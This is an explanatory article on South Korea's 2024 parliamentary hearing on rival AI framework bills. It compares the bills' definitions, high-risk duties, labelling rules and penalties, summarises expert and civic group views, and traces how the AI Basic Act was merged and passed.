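# The Korean National Assembly's 2024 public hearing on the AI framework bills

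## The competing bills before the hearing, to September 2024

On 24 September 2024 the Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee of South Korea's National Assembly held a public hearing on about ten rival bills, each of which would have been the country's first general law on artificial intelligence. Members and witnesses disagreed about how much such a law should restrain AI companies and how much it should help them grow. On 26 December the Assembly passed a single law, the AI Basic Act, whose full title presents it as a framework for developing artificial intelligence and establishing trust in it, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's announcement, *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024) ("A new prologue for the AI age"). It took effect on 22 January 2026. The law firm Shin & Kim, in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) ("National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act"), counted it as the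 world's second general AI law, after the European Union's.

### The committee and the hearing

The committee oversees the Ministry of Science and ICT (the ministry), which sponsors the AI industry and now also enforces the AI Basic Act. Standing committees like this one do most of the Assembly's legislative work. The Ministry of Government Legislation's *2026년도 법제업무편람*, an official handbook on lawmaking, notes that the full Assembly rarely objects to a bill once a committee has approved it.

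Any member can file a bill with the support of nine others. The Speaker refers it to a committee, which normally must wait 20 days before taking up a bill that creates a new law. The sponsor then explains the bill, the committee's professional staff report on its strengths and defects, and members hold a general debate. The committee next holds a public hearing (*gongcheonghoe*), where invited experts give opinions on the bills and answer members' questions. Article 58(6) of the National Assembly Act requires a public hearing or a *cheongmunhoe*, another form of hearing, for any new law, unless the committee votes to skip it. A subcommittee then examines the bill. For a new law, the committee must also read the text clause by clause and cannot waive this step.

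When several bills cover the same subject, the committee usually drafts a single bill, called a committee alternative, to replace them all. The witnesses on 24 September were therefore commenting on proposals that the committee would draw on for a bill it had not yet written.

### A second attempt, under a divided government

The previous Assembly, the 21st, had already tried to pass an AI law. On 16 April 2024 the ministry convened lawyers, academics and industry experts to discuss AI legislation. Some of them urged members to pass the pending bill before the term ended so that companies could invest with less uncertainty, The Asia Business Daily reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations*. The bill had not passed when the 21st Assembly ended in May, so it lapsed. Companies were left to deal with several ministries, each with its own AI policy, according to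 The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly*.

Members of the 22nd Assembly began filing AI bills again almost at once. Ahn Cheol-soo of the ruling People Power Party filed one that was the 53rd bill of any kind in the new term.

However, the politics had become harder for the government after the opposition, led by the Democratic Party, won the April election by a landslide. President Yoon Suk-yeol's People Power Party held the executive, but Yoo (2024), in *South Korea's vice ICT minister talks AI with MLex*, described the opposition's hold on parliament as near-absolute for the next four years. Choi Min-hee of the Democratic Party chaired the committee. The ministry needed opposition votes to pass any law.

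Kang Do-hyun, the vice minister responsible for ICT, told Yoo in July that the proposal was "basically a law for the promotion of innovative policies", with minimal regulation and nothing like Europe's. Kang declined to place South Korea in either the American or the European camp. In Kang's view, the country needed rules that fit its circumstances, because it made advanced chips, had its own developers of large AI models and had a population quick to adopt new technology. A presidential committee would set overall policy while existing agencies continued their own work. Kang also hoped for quick passage, saying the government needs a legal basis for any policy it carries out.

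By late August, concern about deepfakes had led the ministry to add a watermark requirement to that minimum. On the 28th, Kim Nam-chul, a director general at the ministry, said at a public forum that the coming law would require a watermark on content made with generative AI, according to the Asia Business Daily article *Ministry of Science and ICT to Promote Legislation on Generative AI Watermark*. Kim acknowledged that the authorities struggle to reach Telegram even when they know of an offence, because it has no servers in Korea. Other bills of the time responded to the same concern. A weekly digest by Shin & Kim (2024) lists an amendment to the network law, filed the day before the hearing, whose sponsors described sexual deepfakes and illegal recordings as spreading out of control and complained that Telegram, Discord and X were doing little about it.

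### The European comparison

Nearly everyone in this debate measured the Korean proposals against the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. Deloitte's *인공지능(AI) 시대의 새로운 국면, AI 규제와 기업 리스크 관리 전략* (2024) ("A new phase in the AI era") gives examples of each. The Act bans social scoring and the mass collection of facial data as unacceptable risks. Systems that assess loan applicants or claimants of public benefits are high-risk. Chatbots and deepfakes must meet transparency requirements, while spam filters and most other software fall into the lowest level. A company that breaks the bans can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover.

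Korean officials and lawyers tended to treat the Act as one of two models to choose between. Yang (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* ("The Korean AI Basic Act and its limits within social security"), contrasts a European type of law, built around preventing harm to basic rights, with an American type built around industry. At the ministry's April meeting, some participants had argued that South Korea needed a separate framework because, unlike the EU, it had its own AI industry to look after. That argument depends on the assumption that European-style duties would weigh more heavily on a country with domestic developers. It does not settle what people should be able to ask for when an AI system turns them down for a job or a loan, which the bills mostly did not address.

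### What the bills contained

The fullest comparison of the bills is *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024) ("Civil society opinion on the AI bills"), published on 31 October by four civic groups: the digital committee of the lawyers' association Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. The groups wanted a stricter law, and their commentary reflects that, but they quote the main provisions and cite article numbers, so readers can separate the description from the criticism.

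The groups compare eleven bills, while The Korea Times counted ten at the hearing. The difference is almost certainly the bill of Kim Woo-young, an opposition member, which Shin & Kim say was filed on 24 September, the day of the hearing. It could still be considered with the others, since a committee may send a late bill straight to a subcommittee that already has related bills before it.

Most sponsors defined AI as the use of electronic means to reproduce what the human intellect can do, and gave learning, reasoning, perceiving, judging and understanding language as examples. That definition covers a great deal of ordinary software. The four groups pointed out that translation programs did some of this long before neural networks. They preferred the OECD's definition, under which a system counts as AI if it infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or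 decisions.

The definitions of people and companies caused more trouble. Jeong Jeom-sig of the People Power Party, whose bill had nearly the same title as the eventual law, defined an AI business operator as anyone engaged in economic activity related to the AI industry, and a user as anyone who receives an AI product or service. If a hospital buys a diagnostic system, the developer is plainly an operator. The hospital is a user because it receives a product, but it may also be an operator because it provides a service with AI. The patient may be neither. The same is true of a welfare applicant whom a public agency assesses by algorithm, or a suspect whom the police profile without their knowledge. Ahn, Kwon Chil-seung and Hwang Hee divided operators into those who develop AI and those who use it to provide something to others, and Kim Woo-young similarly distinguished providers from deployers.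 No sponsor clearly covered affected persons, the people an AI system helps to make decisions about, who may never use the system themselves.

**High-risk areas.** Nine of the eleven bills used the term high-risk-area AI and attached the law's main duties to AI used in certain fields. Jeong's list was typical:

- the supply of energy and drinking water
- the provision and use of health care
- medical devices
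- the safe management of nuclear material and nuclear facilities
- the analysis of biometric data, such as faces, fingerprints and irises, in criminal investigations and arrests
- judgments with a major effect on a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan screening
- the main operation of vehicles, transport facilities and traffic systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect citizens, such as who qualifies for a public service or what they must pay
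- other AI with a major effect on safety, health or basic rights, as specified by presidential decree

The last item lets the government add to the list by decree, without going back to the Assembly. Until it does, AI that grades students, reads emotions or assists a court is not covered unless one of the broader items applies. The list could also cover too much because it is organized by field. On a literal reading, software that books hospital appointments could count as high-risk-area AI alongside software that diagnoses cancer. Kwon and Hwang instead used the term high-risk AI, which the civic groups preferred because a system's risk depends on more than the field it is used in.

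The other lists differed in a few categories. Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party left out transport and decisions by public bodies. Ahn included the processing of biometric data outside police work. Hwang's list was the broadest, adding immigration and asylum decisions and the state's use of AI in investigation and prosecution. Kwon's bill had no list and left every category to be set by decree.

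Eight of the bills gave operators in these fields much the same duties. Article 28 of Jeong's bill required operators to run a risk management plan, keep documents showing what they had done, protect users, and put people in charge of supervising the system. They also had to prepare explanations of the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, though only "as far as technically possible". The national AI committee could add other measures.

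Under this qualification, operators would have had to provide the least explanation for the systems whose decisions are hardest to explain, even though an explanation would be most useful for those systems. Article 28 also does not distinguish between the firm that builds a system and the firm that deploys it, although they know different things about it.

Hwang's bill set separate duties for developers and for businesses using the system. Developers had to assess risks to life and physical safety, keep records that investigators could use to trace failures, strengthen cybersecurity and disclose how the algorithm works in principle. Businesses using the system had to monitor it continuously, tell users that they were dealing with high-risk AI and explain any serious danger. Lee Hoon-ki, another opposition member, wanted operators to make an effort to assess the impact of their AI but did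 not oblige them to do so. Kim Woo-young, also in the opposition, wanted operators to request an official ruling on whether a product was high-risk before offering it, and required those behind high-risk general-purpose models to report on their training data, safety tests and cybersecurity.

None of the eleven bills punished an operator for breaching its high-risk duties. Most confined their penalties to leaks of confidential information and similar offences by people doing official work under the law. The bills of Bae Jun-young of the People Power Party and Lee also penalised misuse of the planned AI policy centre's name. Under the bills of three opposition members, Kim Woo-young, Cho In-chul and Han Min-soo, the minister could recommend that an operator comply with its duties. According to the civic groups, the ministry answered that penalties would first need social consensus. The groups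 conceded that the duties were too vague to punish anyone for breaching them, and concluded that the Assembly should clarify the duties and add penalties at the same time.

**Prohibited AI.** Only Kwon's bill proposed to ban certain uses of AI outright. The ban carried a penalty, but Article 21 left the choice of what to prohibit entirely to a presidential decree, while writing broad exceptions into the law itself. The EU had instead named the banned uses in its statute, with narrower exceptions for each.

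**Labelling.** Six bills contained a duty to tell users that a service uses generative AI and to mark its output as AI-made. Their sponsors were Ahn, Jeong, Bae, Han, Lee and Min Hyung-bae, another opposition member. Jeong's bill was public by 1 July, so the watermark that the ministry announced in late August was mostly a promise to keep an existing proposal. Only Jeong added a duty to make generative AI safe.

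The bills from Kim Seong-won (Article 11) and Kim Woo-young (Article 14) both included a "permit first, regulate later" clause, which allowed new AI products by default and left restrictions until they proved necessary. Members of the 21st Assembly had dropped such a clause from their bill after civic groups objected. The clause could weaken the rest of the law, because a regulator that wanted to act on a risk before anyone was harmed would have to argue against the law's default.

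Hwang's bill was the only one to give individuals rights they could invoke themselves. Under Article 21, a user of high-risk AI could demand an explanation, object to or refuse the product or service, and ask for the relevant records. If the operator refused to hand over the records, the user could apply for an order. But only users had these rights, so a welfare applicant assessed by an agency's algorithm might have had none. The EU AI Act gives the right to an explanation to people affected by a high-risk system's decision.

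### How far the parties really differed

According to The Korea Times, the ruling party put promoting industry first, while the opposition prioritized safety. Readers can check this against the bills because Shin & Kim record which side each sponsor was on. Of the eleven sponsors, four were from the ruling party and seven from the opposition.

| Provision | Ruling-party bills (4) | Opposition bills (7) |
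|---|---|---|
| List of high-risk fields in the bill itself | Ahn, Jeong, Kim Seong-won, Bae | Cho, Min, Han, Hwang, Lee, Kim Woo-young |
| Operators' duties on Jeong's pattern | Ahn, Jeong, Bae | Cho, Min, Han, Lee, Kim Woo-young |
| Generative AI labelling | Ahn, Jeong, Bae | Min, Han, Lee |
| Non-discrimination and transparency as principles | Ahn | Kwon, Hwang |
| AI safety institute | Ahn, Jeong | none |
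| Permit first, regulate later | Kim Seong-won | Kim Woo-young |
| Prohibited AI | none | Kwon |
| Rights to explanation and objection | none | Hwang |
| Penalty for breach of high-risk duties | none | none |

The summary is right about the outliers. The only ban, the only individual rights and the only mention of impact assessment came from opposition bills. Apart from Kim Woo-young's bill, which was submitted too late for the press count of ten, the only bill with a permit-first clause came from the ruling party.

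In most respects, the bills did not divide neatly between a ruling party that favored industry and an opposition that favored regulation. Three of the four ruling-party sponsors wanted labels on generative AI, against three of seven in the opposition, and only ruling-party members provided for an AI safety institute. Cho, from the opposition, and Kim Seong-won, from the ruling party, filed bills with the same title, on promoting the AI industry and securing trust, and with bill numbers only two apart. Kim Woo-young, also from the opposition, justified a special law mainly by citing the trillions of dollars that consultants expected AI to add to the world economy and South Korea's lack of a body to steer the industry. All eleven bills also assumed that the ministry responsible for promoting the industry would be in charge of the law.

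The opposition had enough seats to pass a law close to the European act. Five of its seven bills instead set out duties for operators that ruling-party members could have signed, and in most cases had signed. This was probably because members on both sides were working from the text that lapsed in May.

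## What the experts said on 24 September 2024

The hearing covered two sets of bills: the AI bills, and others on digital inclusion, which means helping people such as older users to cope with digital services. Newspapers reported the views of four witnesses on the AI bills:

- Bae Kyung-hoon, head of LG AI Research, the LG group's AI laboratory
- Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University and president of the Korean Artificial Intelligence Law Association
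- Ko Hwan-kyoung, an attorney at the law firm Lee & Ko
- Yoo Seung-ik, a research professor at Handong University and deputy director at People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, one of the four civic groups that compared the bills in October

The fullest English account is The Asia Business Daily's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox for Korean AI*. It is translated from Korean and contains some errors. A subheading dates the hearing to 24 April, before the new Assembly had convened, and Bae's name appears as "Baek". A caption in the same newspaper's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill, 'Green Light'* gives the correct date. The Korea Times carried a shorter report, also translated from Korean. Both newspapers give only a few sentences to each witness.

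Many participants wanted the Act to contain only essential provisions and leave the details to other rules, according to The Korea Times. They differed on which provisions were essential.

### Bae Kyung-hoon on minimal standards

Bae, who became minister of science and ICT the following year, wanted a law centred on promoting the industry. The Korea Times reported that Bae proposed a minimal set of standards, which the Assembly would amend as public discussion continued. The law would define AI and the products and companies involved, and offer guidelines on safety and development.

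Bae mainly argued that companies already have good reason to behave well. Bae told the committee that many had adopted ethical principles for AI, and that LG had gone further by setting up a red team to attack its own models and find their weaknesses. LG was also building a data governance system to check for copyright and privacy problems. Bae said companies must do this work because their survival depends on customer trust. The Asia Business Daily also quotes Bae as saying that regulation should aim to prevent misuse and leave the technology itself alone.

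The argument from trust works best when the customer is also the person at risk. Someone who gets bad answers from a chatbot can switch to another. But the customer for hiring software is the employer, who may be happy with a program that saves time and wrongly rejects a few good applicants. The applicants cannot choose the software and may never learn that it ranked them. Much the same is true of lending and public benefits, which most of the bills listed as high-risk areas.

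A red team is useful, but LG decides what its team tests and how much of the results to publish. Most of the bills left verification and certification to voluntary, government-supported private schemes. The four civic groups argued that certification would mean little until the law set out clear duties. They wanted the supervisory authority to designate competent certifiers and keep monitoring them. They also pointed out that South Korea already had certification systems for information security and personal data.

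Bae's focus on misuse suits deepfakes, where someone uses a tool to hurt another person, but it is less useful when a system fails in ordinary use. The civic groups cited such a failure from November 2023, when an industrial robot mistook a worker for a box and crushed the worker to death. Bae may have meant misuse to include careless deployment, but neither newspaper quotes Bae on this.

Bae and the civic groups both said something similar, that nobody had yet worked out the detailed rules, but they disagreed about timing. Bae wanted to pass a thin law and improve it. The groups saw no need to hurry through a law that would do little about high-risk AI. They argued that the government already had a legal basis for promoting new technology in the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, and that the ministry had budgeted about 900 billion won for AI and digital innovation in 2025. But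 they thought waiting would make it harder to ban the most dangerous uses, because companies that had already built such systems would resist.

Passing a thin law first would at least have given companies the common definitions they lacked. But it relied on the Assembly returning to the subject, and the previous attempt at an AI law, from December 2022, had not produced one by May 2024. Amending a law is easier than passing a new one, but an amendment still needs enough votes.

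### Choi Kyung-jin on principles and exceptions

Choi Kyung-jin also wanted a short Act, but on the grounds that AI raises different problems in a hospital than in a bank. A medical device regulator, for example, knows things about diagnosis that no general AI law could capture. Choi thought the Act should contain only the most basic principles that apply everywhere, and that each field should have rules suited to it.

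Much then depends on which principles the Act contains. Most of the bills listed safety and reliability, respect for creativity, and help for people adapting to change, but left out non-discrimination and transparency. A principle of respect for creativity would do very little for a rejected loan applicant. Sector rules also take time, and some fields have no obvious regulator to write them.

Choi then proposed three special exceptions to speed up AI development, which were quite specific for a law of basic principles. They are compatible with such a law if one sees training data as a problem common to every sector, since a medical model and a translation model both run into privacy and copyright law. But the Act would be lopsided, because developers would get concrete permissions at once while the people whose data they used would wait for sector rules to protect them.

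Choi first proposed a sandbox for personal data, which would let companies try something under supervision without meeting all the usual rules. South Korea already had regulatory sandboxes, but Choi said they mainly relaxed market-entry rules and did not lift prohibitions on particular acts. A company might therefore get permission to offer a service but still be unable to use the data it needed. Choi wanted developers to be able to use original personal data, or to train models on it in a secure environment, within limits that fit the Personal Information Protection Act.

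Original data can matter a good deal. For example, a driving system may learn less about pedestrians from street video in which every face is blurred. But the people in the video have not agreed to this use, and a secure training environment does not by itself stop a finished model from revealing what it learned. The civic groups also objected to a sandbox clause in Cho In-chul's bill because a law on ICT convergence already provided for sandboxes. Choi's answer was that the existing sandboxes did not cover the prohibitions that mattered. Even so, amending the Personal Information Protection Act might have been more direct.

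The second exception would let developers collect and use copyrighted works for training without consent, and pay for them afterwards at a low but reasonable rate. Choi's reason is garbled in the English translation, but it seems to have been that it is unclear whose work goes into a model. If so, it has some merit, because a developer that trains on millions of web pages cannot realistically negotiate with every author.

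But the same uncertainty makes it difficult to pay people later, because somebody has to decide who receives the money without knowing whose work went into the model. A collective fund could distribute it by a rough formula, as funds for broadcast music do, although authors would lose the power to refuse and much of their power to bargain over the price. The civic groups wanted companies to publish an outline of their training data and explain how they had dealt with copyright and privacy. Without this, they argued, people whose rights a company had infringed would have no way to respond. Such disclosure would also have made Choi's scheme more workable. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*, members still disagreed about copyright in AI data when the bill reached the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 17 December, and the ministry answered that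 later legislation could deal with such matters.

**Public data.** Government bodies hold much useful data that they do not release, partly because it contains personal information. Choi proposed licensing companies to use it. A company would apply, pass an evaluation, and take over the basic responsibility for handling the data properly. If its service later exposed or generated personal information, the company would be liable.

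This addresses an incentive problem, since officials who release data take the blame for leaks but get little credit for successful products. It also had some support in the opposition. Lee Hae-min of the Rebuilding Korea Party, a smaller opposition party, told The Asia Business Daily in late November that opening machine-readable public data was the most important way to promote the industry (*Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*). But liability applies only after the information is released. People often have no choice about giving data to the state, for instance when they apply for benefits, so the evaluation before release would have to be demanding. The newspaper does not record who Choi thought should do that evaluation.

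### Ko Hwan-kyoung on definitions

Ko wanted the Act to work alongside foreign rules and asked the committee to look closely at the Act's definitions of "AI" and "AI systems". The Asia Business Daily reports that Ko mentioned the separate definition clauses in the EU AI Act and the American executive order on AI. Ko thought reasonable definitions would keep the regulation from becoming too broad.

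The distinction between AI and an AI system matters in practice. Most of the bills define AI as a technology in general, but duties have to apply to something more definite, such as a particular product that a company sells and an inspector can examine. A shared definition also lets a Korean software exporter check once, rather than in every market, whether its product counts as an AI system.

The lawyer from a large commercial firm and the civic groups had similar views on how to define AI. The groups said they preferred the OECD's definition partly because the EU, the American order and the Council of Europe's AI treaty all used it.

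A narrower definition of AI would exempt ordinary software, but it might also exempt some software that harms people. Suppose a welfare office uses a program that applies a long list of rules written by officials. The program arguably infers nothing, so it might fall outside the OECD's definition, which depends on inference. But an applicant it wrongly refuses is as badly off as one wrongly refused by a neural network. The list of high-risk uses can limit regulation more precisely than a narrower definition, because it concerns what a system is for.

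Foreign law can also change. President Trump revoked the American executive order in January 2025, four months after the hearing. It was safer to aim for compatibility with the OECD's definition than with any one government's rules, and a common definition would not have obliged the Assembly to copy Europe's duties or fines.

### Yoo Seung-ik on duties and supervision

Yoo accepted that promoting the industry was important but said the bills contained too little regulation. The Asia Business Daily reported that Yoo wanted the law to specify who had to comply, what each of them had to do, and where people could complain when asserting their rights. The Korea Times presented Yoo mainly as an advocate of effective and appropriate enforcement.

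These demands depend on one another. A regulator cannot fairly fine a company for breaking an unclear duty, and a complaints office can do little if the law does not say who was responsible. The bills were weak on all of these points, and only Hwang Hee's bill provided for anything like a complaints office, an AI dispute mediation committee.

Yoo also wanted an independent supervisor, citing a recommendation from South Korea's National Human Rights Commission. The government had recently created a National AI Committee, but Yoo said it did not amount to a system of regulation or supervision. The civic groups date the committee's launch to 26 September, two days after the hearing, so Yoo was probably referring to its creation on paper. Ten of the eleven bills provided for such a committee, five under the president and five under the prime minister. The groups expected the ministry to do the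 actual work under any of these committees, and complained that it had concentrated on promoting the industry and had shown little expertise or interest in safety and human rights.

Yoo's position had support in both European and American rules, though the two are usually contrasted. The EU AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority. In the United States, the groups noted, rules made under the executive order gave people affected by federal agencies' AI a human review, a way to appeal and, where possible, a way to opt out.

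Part of the case against Yoo was the ministry's view that the country was still in the early stages of adopting AI and should keep regulation to a minimum. A new regulator would also need specialists, whom the ministry and the companies were competing to hire, and its work would overlap with that of existing bodies, such as the medical device and personal data regulators. These objections don't make it easier to trust a ministry to regulate an industry whose growth it exists to promote. The Assembly could have left technical standards to the ministry and given complaints to another body.

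Lee Hae-min gave another reply in the November interview, when asked about civic groups' anger that the law would not prohibit any AI. "Regulation must be practical," Lee said. "You cannot regulate imagination." Lee saw the Act as a framework that later laws could fill in. But some of the uses that the EU had banned already existed, such as the database of faces that the American company Clearview AI built from pictures on the internet. The reply is even weaker against what Yoo asked for at the hearing, since hospitals, banks and public agencies were already using AI systems.

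### The hospital and the patient

Yoo's first demand was that the law should say who must comply. In their October opinion, the civic groups used the example of a hospital to show why this mattered, but neither newspaper reports that Yoo used it at the hearing.

Suppose a company sells a hospital an AI system that reads chest scans. The system misses a tumour, the doctor relies on it, and the patient goes home untreated.

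Under Jeong Jeom-sig's bill, the hospital is a user, and it is also an operator if treating patients with the help of AI counts as economic activity related to the AI industry. The patient is also a user if the diagnosis they received counts as an AI service, but has no status under the bill if it is simply medical care.

Two other bills are clearer about the hospital. It seems to count as an operator that uses AI to provide a service under Kwon Chil-seung's bill, and it is clearly a deployer under Kim Woo-young's. But Kim's bill keeps the usual definition of a user, so the hospital is also a user, and the patient's status remains uncertain.

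Who owes duties to whom depends on whether the hospital is a user or an operator. If it is only a user under Jeong's bill, the company's plan for protecting users protects the hospital, and the bill places no duty on the hospital towards the patient. If the hospital is an operator, it has to prepare explanations of a system it did not build, including an outline of training data it has probably never seen. Hwang's bill gave users a right to an explanation, so on one reading the hospital could demand to know why the system missed the tumour, but the patient could not.

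The civic groups would have divided the duties according to what each party knows. The company would check that its training data was suitable, give the hospital proper information about the system, and keep technical documents and logs so that investigators could trace a failure. The hospital would follow the company's instructions, monitor the system in use, take care over the data it entered, and report accidents to the company and the regulator. It would also have to tell the patient about the AI or explain its part in the diagnosis. Patients who were harmed could complain to a public authority.

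The argument for Choi's preference for sector rules is strongest in health care. Medical-device regulation already applies to some diagnostic software, and a patient can sue a negligent hospital without any AI law. A job applicant or welfare claimant usually has less legal protection. But even a patient may struggle to prove what went wrong if nobody had to keep the system's records. That is a fairly strong argument for putting at least a record-keeping duty in a general law, whatever the health authorities add to it.

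By November, Lee Hae-min shared part of this view, and may have held it all along. Lee warned that a law aimed at companies and direct users could leave out the people AI affects, and gave the example of a celebrity whose voice someone had used to train a voice model. The Act now in force distinguishes developers from businesses that provide products or services using AI. But Shin & Kim explain that someone who merely uses AI output to make their own content counts as a user, so it still matters whether a hospital provides an AI service or only uses one.

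### Questions from members and the chair's request

Members questioned at least two people, Vice Minister Kang Do-hyun and Ko. Photographs in The Asia Business Daily show both answering questions (*Deputy Minister Kang Dohyun Speaking at the Public Hearing*, 2024; *National Assembly Science and ICT Committee Holds Public Hearing*), but the captions don't include the questions or the answers.

The newspapers also quote no witness on two of the most important parts of the bills, the duties for high-risk AI (the bills' term before "high-impact") and generative AI labelling, although the ministry had promised a watermark requirement less than a month earlier. The Korea Times mentions civic groups' worries about deepfakes but does not connect them with anyone's testimony.

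Choi Min-hee, the committee's chair, urged members to combine the bills into one. This was practical because the two parties' bills already had so much text in common. Her request probably favoured Bae's position over Yoo's, because members could most easily agree on the shared provisions, and little of what Yoo wanted was in more than one bill.

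## From the hearing to a single law, October to December 2024

A subcommittee merged the competing bills into one text eight weeks after the hearing, and the Assembly passed it into law five weeks later. The four civic groups' main attempt to influence the result was their joint opinion of 31 October, which compared the eleven bills.

### What the civic groups asked for

The four groups wanted six main changes:

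- bans written into the law itself, with narrow exceptions for each banned use
- a longer list of high-risk uses, including emotion recognition, educational assessment, court rulings, elections, and military and intelligence work
- penalties for breaching high-risk duties, and compulsory impact assessments for operators that use high-risk AI
- rights for affected persons, including a right to complain to a public authority
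- duties for companies behind general-purpose AI, such as publishing an outline of their training data
- a supervisor independent of the ministry

The demand about general-purpose AI was partly about wording. Most bills that dealt with such models applied only to "generative" AI, which produces text, pictures or sound. The groups pointed out that the same models can also make predictions and decisions, which a duty to label generated content does not cover.

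Oh Byoung-il, president of the civic group Jinbonet, wrote in an article for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) that industry, like the ministry, thought South Korea was at too early a stage for much regulation. Companies wanted the state to build up their competitiveness first and add rules gradually. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the government also objected that only the EU had banned certain kinds of AI and that bans could hold back the industry. Two of the four groups produced that study, so its account of the government's reasons comes from critics.

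The groups answered with examples of AI already in use. They said that KB Kookmin Bank had dismissed 240 call-centre workers at once in December 2023 after introducing an AI service, and that police, prosecutors and welfare agencies were also adopting AI. The bank's case shows how fast AI was spreading, but none of the six demands would have saved the call-centre jobs.

The early-stage argument is a weak objection to bans. A ban on social scoring would have done the industry little harm if no Korean company was building such a system, and if one was, the early stage had already passed. But bans could also have affected the state. Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) lists eight practices that the EU prohibits, including certain predictions of individual crime and real-time biometric identification by police in public places. Oh wrote that Korean police had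 reportedly finished developing and testing cameras meant to identify and track people and predict crime. European-style bans might have stopped some uses of these cameras.

### A deal and a one-day vote

The two parties' policy chiefs agreed on the AI Basic Act on 13 November, according to The Asia Business Daily (also called Asia Economy), which reported no terms. On 21 November, the committee's bill subcommittee approved a merged text. The subcommittee dealt with the AI bills, digital inclusion and the repeal of a mobile-phone subsidy law in a single five-hour meeting, according to the same newspaper's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed*.

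By then there were 19 bills to merge. Shin & Kim count five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two joint bills. Eight of the 19 were not among the eleven that the civic groups had compared three weeks earlier. Choi Min-hee, the committee's chair, and Lee Hae-min each sponsored one of those eight.

On the day of the vote, the ministry added Article 40, which created its fact-finding power and allows officials to enter an operator's offices and examine its books and documents. The ministry told members that it needed the power to deal with problems such as deepfake crimes, and they reportedly accepted the article without much discussion. An aide to one committee member complained anonymously that the state could now investigate companies whenever it wanted, under a law meant to promote them.

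The aide overstated the minister's power to investigate. The minister may use it only after discovering or suspecting a breach of certain duties, or after receiving a report or complaint about one. Suspicion is still a low threshold. The ministry's explanation was too narrow, because Article 40 also covers duties on high-impact AI and very large models, which have little to do with deepfakes.

Asia Economy reported that members had discussed the subject only once, on 3 September, before the vote. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy complained the day after the vote of "only one or two non-transparent reviews", and Chang and colleagues counted two subcommittee meetings. These figures agree if the second meeting was the one on 21 November, the day of the vote. In that case, the subcommittee discussed the bills three weeks before the public hearing and not again until the day it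 voted, which would have given members one crowded session in which to use the witnesses' testimony.

The committee had also spent the three days before the vote on a confirmation hearing for the nominee to head KBS, the public broadcaster. Some members' staff prepared for the subcommittee overnight. Sangchul Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, describes this as a lasting problem, with fights over broadcasting crowding out technology policy. The paper adds that only three of the committee's twenty members had a background in science or IT.

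The Act's supporters could point to a longer history. A member had first proposed an AI bill in July 2020, according to Asia Economy's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*, and a subcommittee of the previous Assembly had approved a merged text in February 2023. Chang and colleagues themselves considered the new text not much different from the 2023 one. This history is a reasonable defence of the parts that members inherited, but not of Article 40, which they first saw on the day they approved it.

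### What the merged text did with the disputed points

**From "high-risk" to "high-impact".** On 31 October, most of the bills in the groups' comparison still used the term "high-risk-area AI". By the vote on 21 November, "high-impact AI" had replaced it. In an interview with Lee Hae-min, the Asia Business Daily credited Lee with proposing the new term. Sangchul Park links it to Canada's Bill C-27, which included a general AI law and lapsed in January 2025. Members changed the definition as well as the name, but neither account explains why they preferred the new term.

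Article 2 sets two conditions, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A system must operate in a listed area and have the potential to significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. Software that only books hospital appointments should therefore fall outside the definition, even though health care is a listed area. This partly matches the groups' view that the law should regulate risky systems rather than whole fields.

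The groups had less success with the list itself. It now included the assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school, but still omitted emotion recognition, court decisions, elections and the analysis of biometric data outside police work. The government could, however, add other areas by decree.

Members kept the broad definition of AI used in most of the bills and added a narrower one for an "AI system", based, like the OECD's, on what the system infers. The witness Choi Kyung-jin later wrote in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the Act's promotional provisions rely on broad concepts such as AI and AI technology, while its regulation is aimed mainly at high-impact and generative AI. The broad definition can therefore help a company get support without placing duties on it.

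The Act does not ban any use of AI. The Asia Business Daily attributes this omission to industry's fear of excessive regulation. Members also left out the "permit first, regulate later" clause.

Article 31(1) requires operators to tell users in advance that a product or service relies on high-impact or generative AI. Article 31(2) requires them to mark the output of generative AI as AI-made. Article 31(3) also requires them to disclose clearly when AI has produced sounds, images or video that people could mistake for reality. Sangchul Park criticises Articles 31(2) and 31(3) as redundant, since a convincing deepfake made with generative AI falls under both.

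Article 32 applies to systems trained with more computing power than a threshold set by decree. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and report the results to the ministry. This was the closest the Act came to regulating general-purpose AI itself. The Act did not require developers to publish an outline of their training data.

Article 43 capped fines at 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars at the time, and applied them to three kinds of breach. For most duties, an operator could be fined only after ignoring a ministry order under Article 40(3) to stop or correct a violation.

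| Duty | Article | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users in advance about high-impact or generative AI | 31(1) | Fine |
| Label generative AI output and disclose deepfakes | 31(2) and (3) | Investigation and order; fine if the operator disobeys |
| Manage the risks of very large systems and report the results | 32(1) and (2) | Investigation and order; fine if the operator disobeys |
| Manage risks, explain results, protect users and supervise high-impact AI | 34(1) | Investigation and order; fine if the operator disobeys |
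| Try to assess the effects of high-impact AI on basic rights | 35 | No fine |
| Appoint a local representative, for large foreign operators | 36(1) | Fine |

A company could therefore run hiring software with no risk management plan and pay no fine, as long as it produced a plan when the ministry ordered it to. This lets honest firms correct mistakes under a new and vague law, but it also gives less careful firms a reason to wait until someone complains. A fine of 30 million won would barely affect a large company, whereas the EU's fines rise with turnover.

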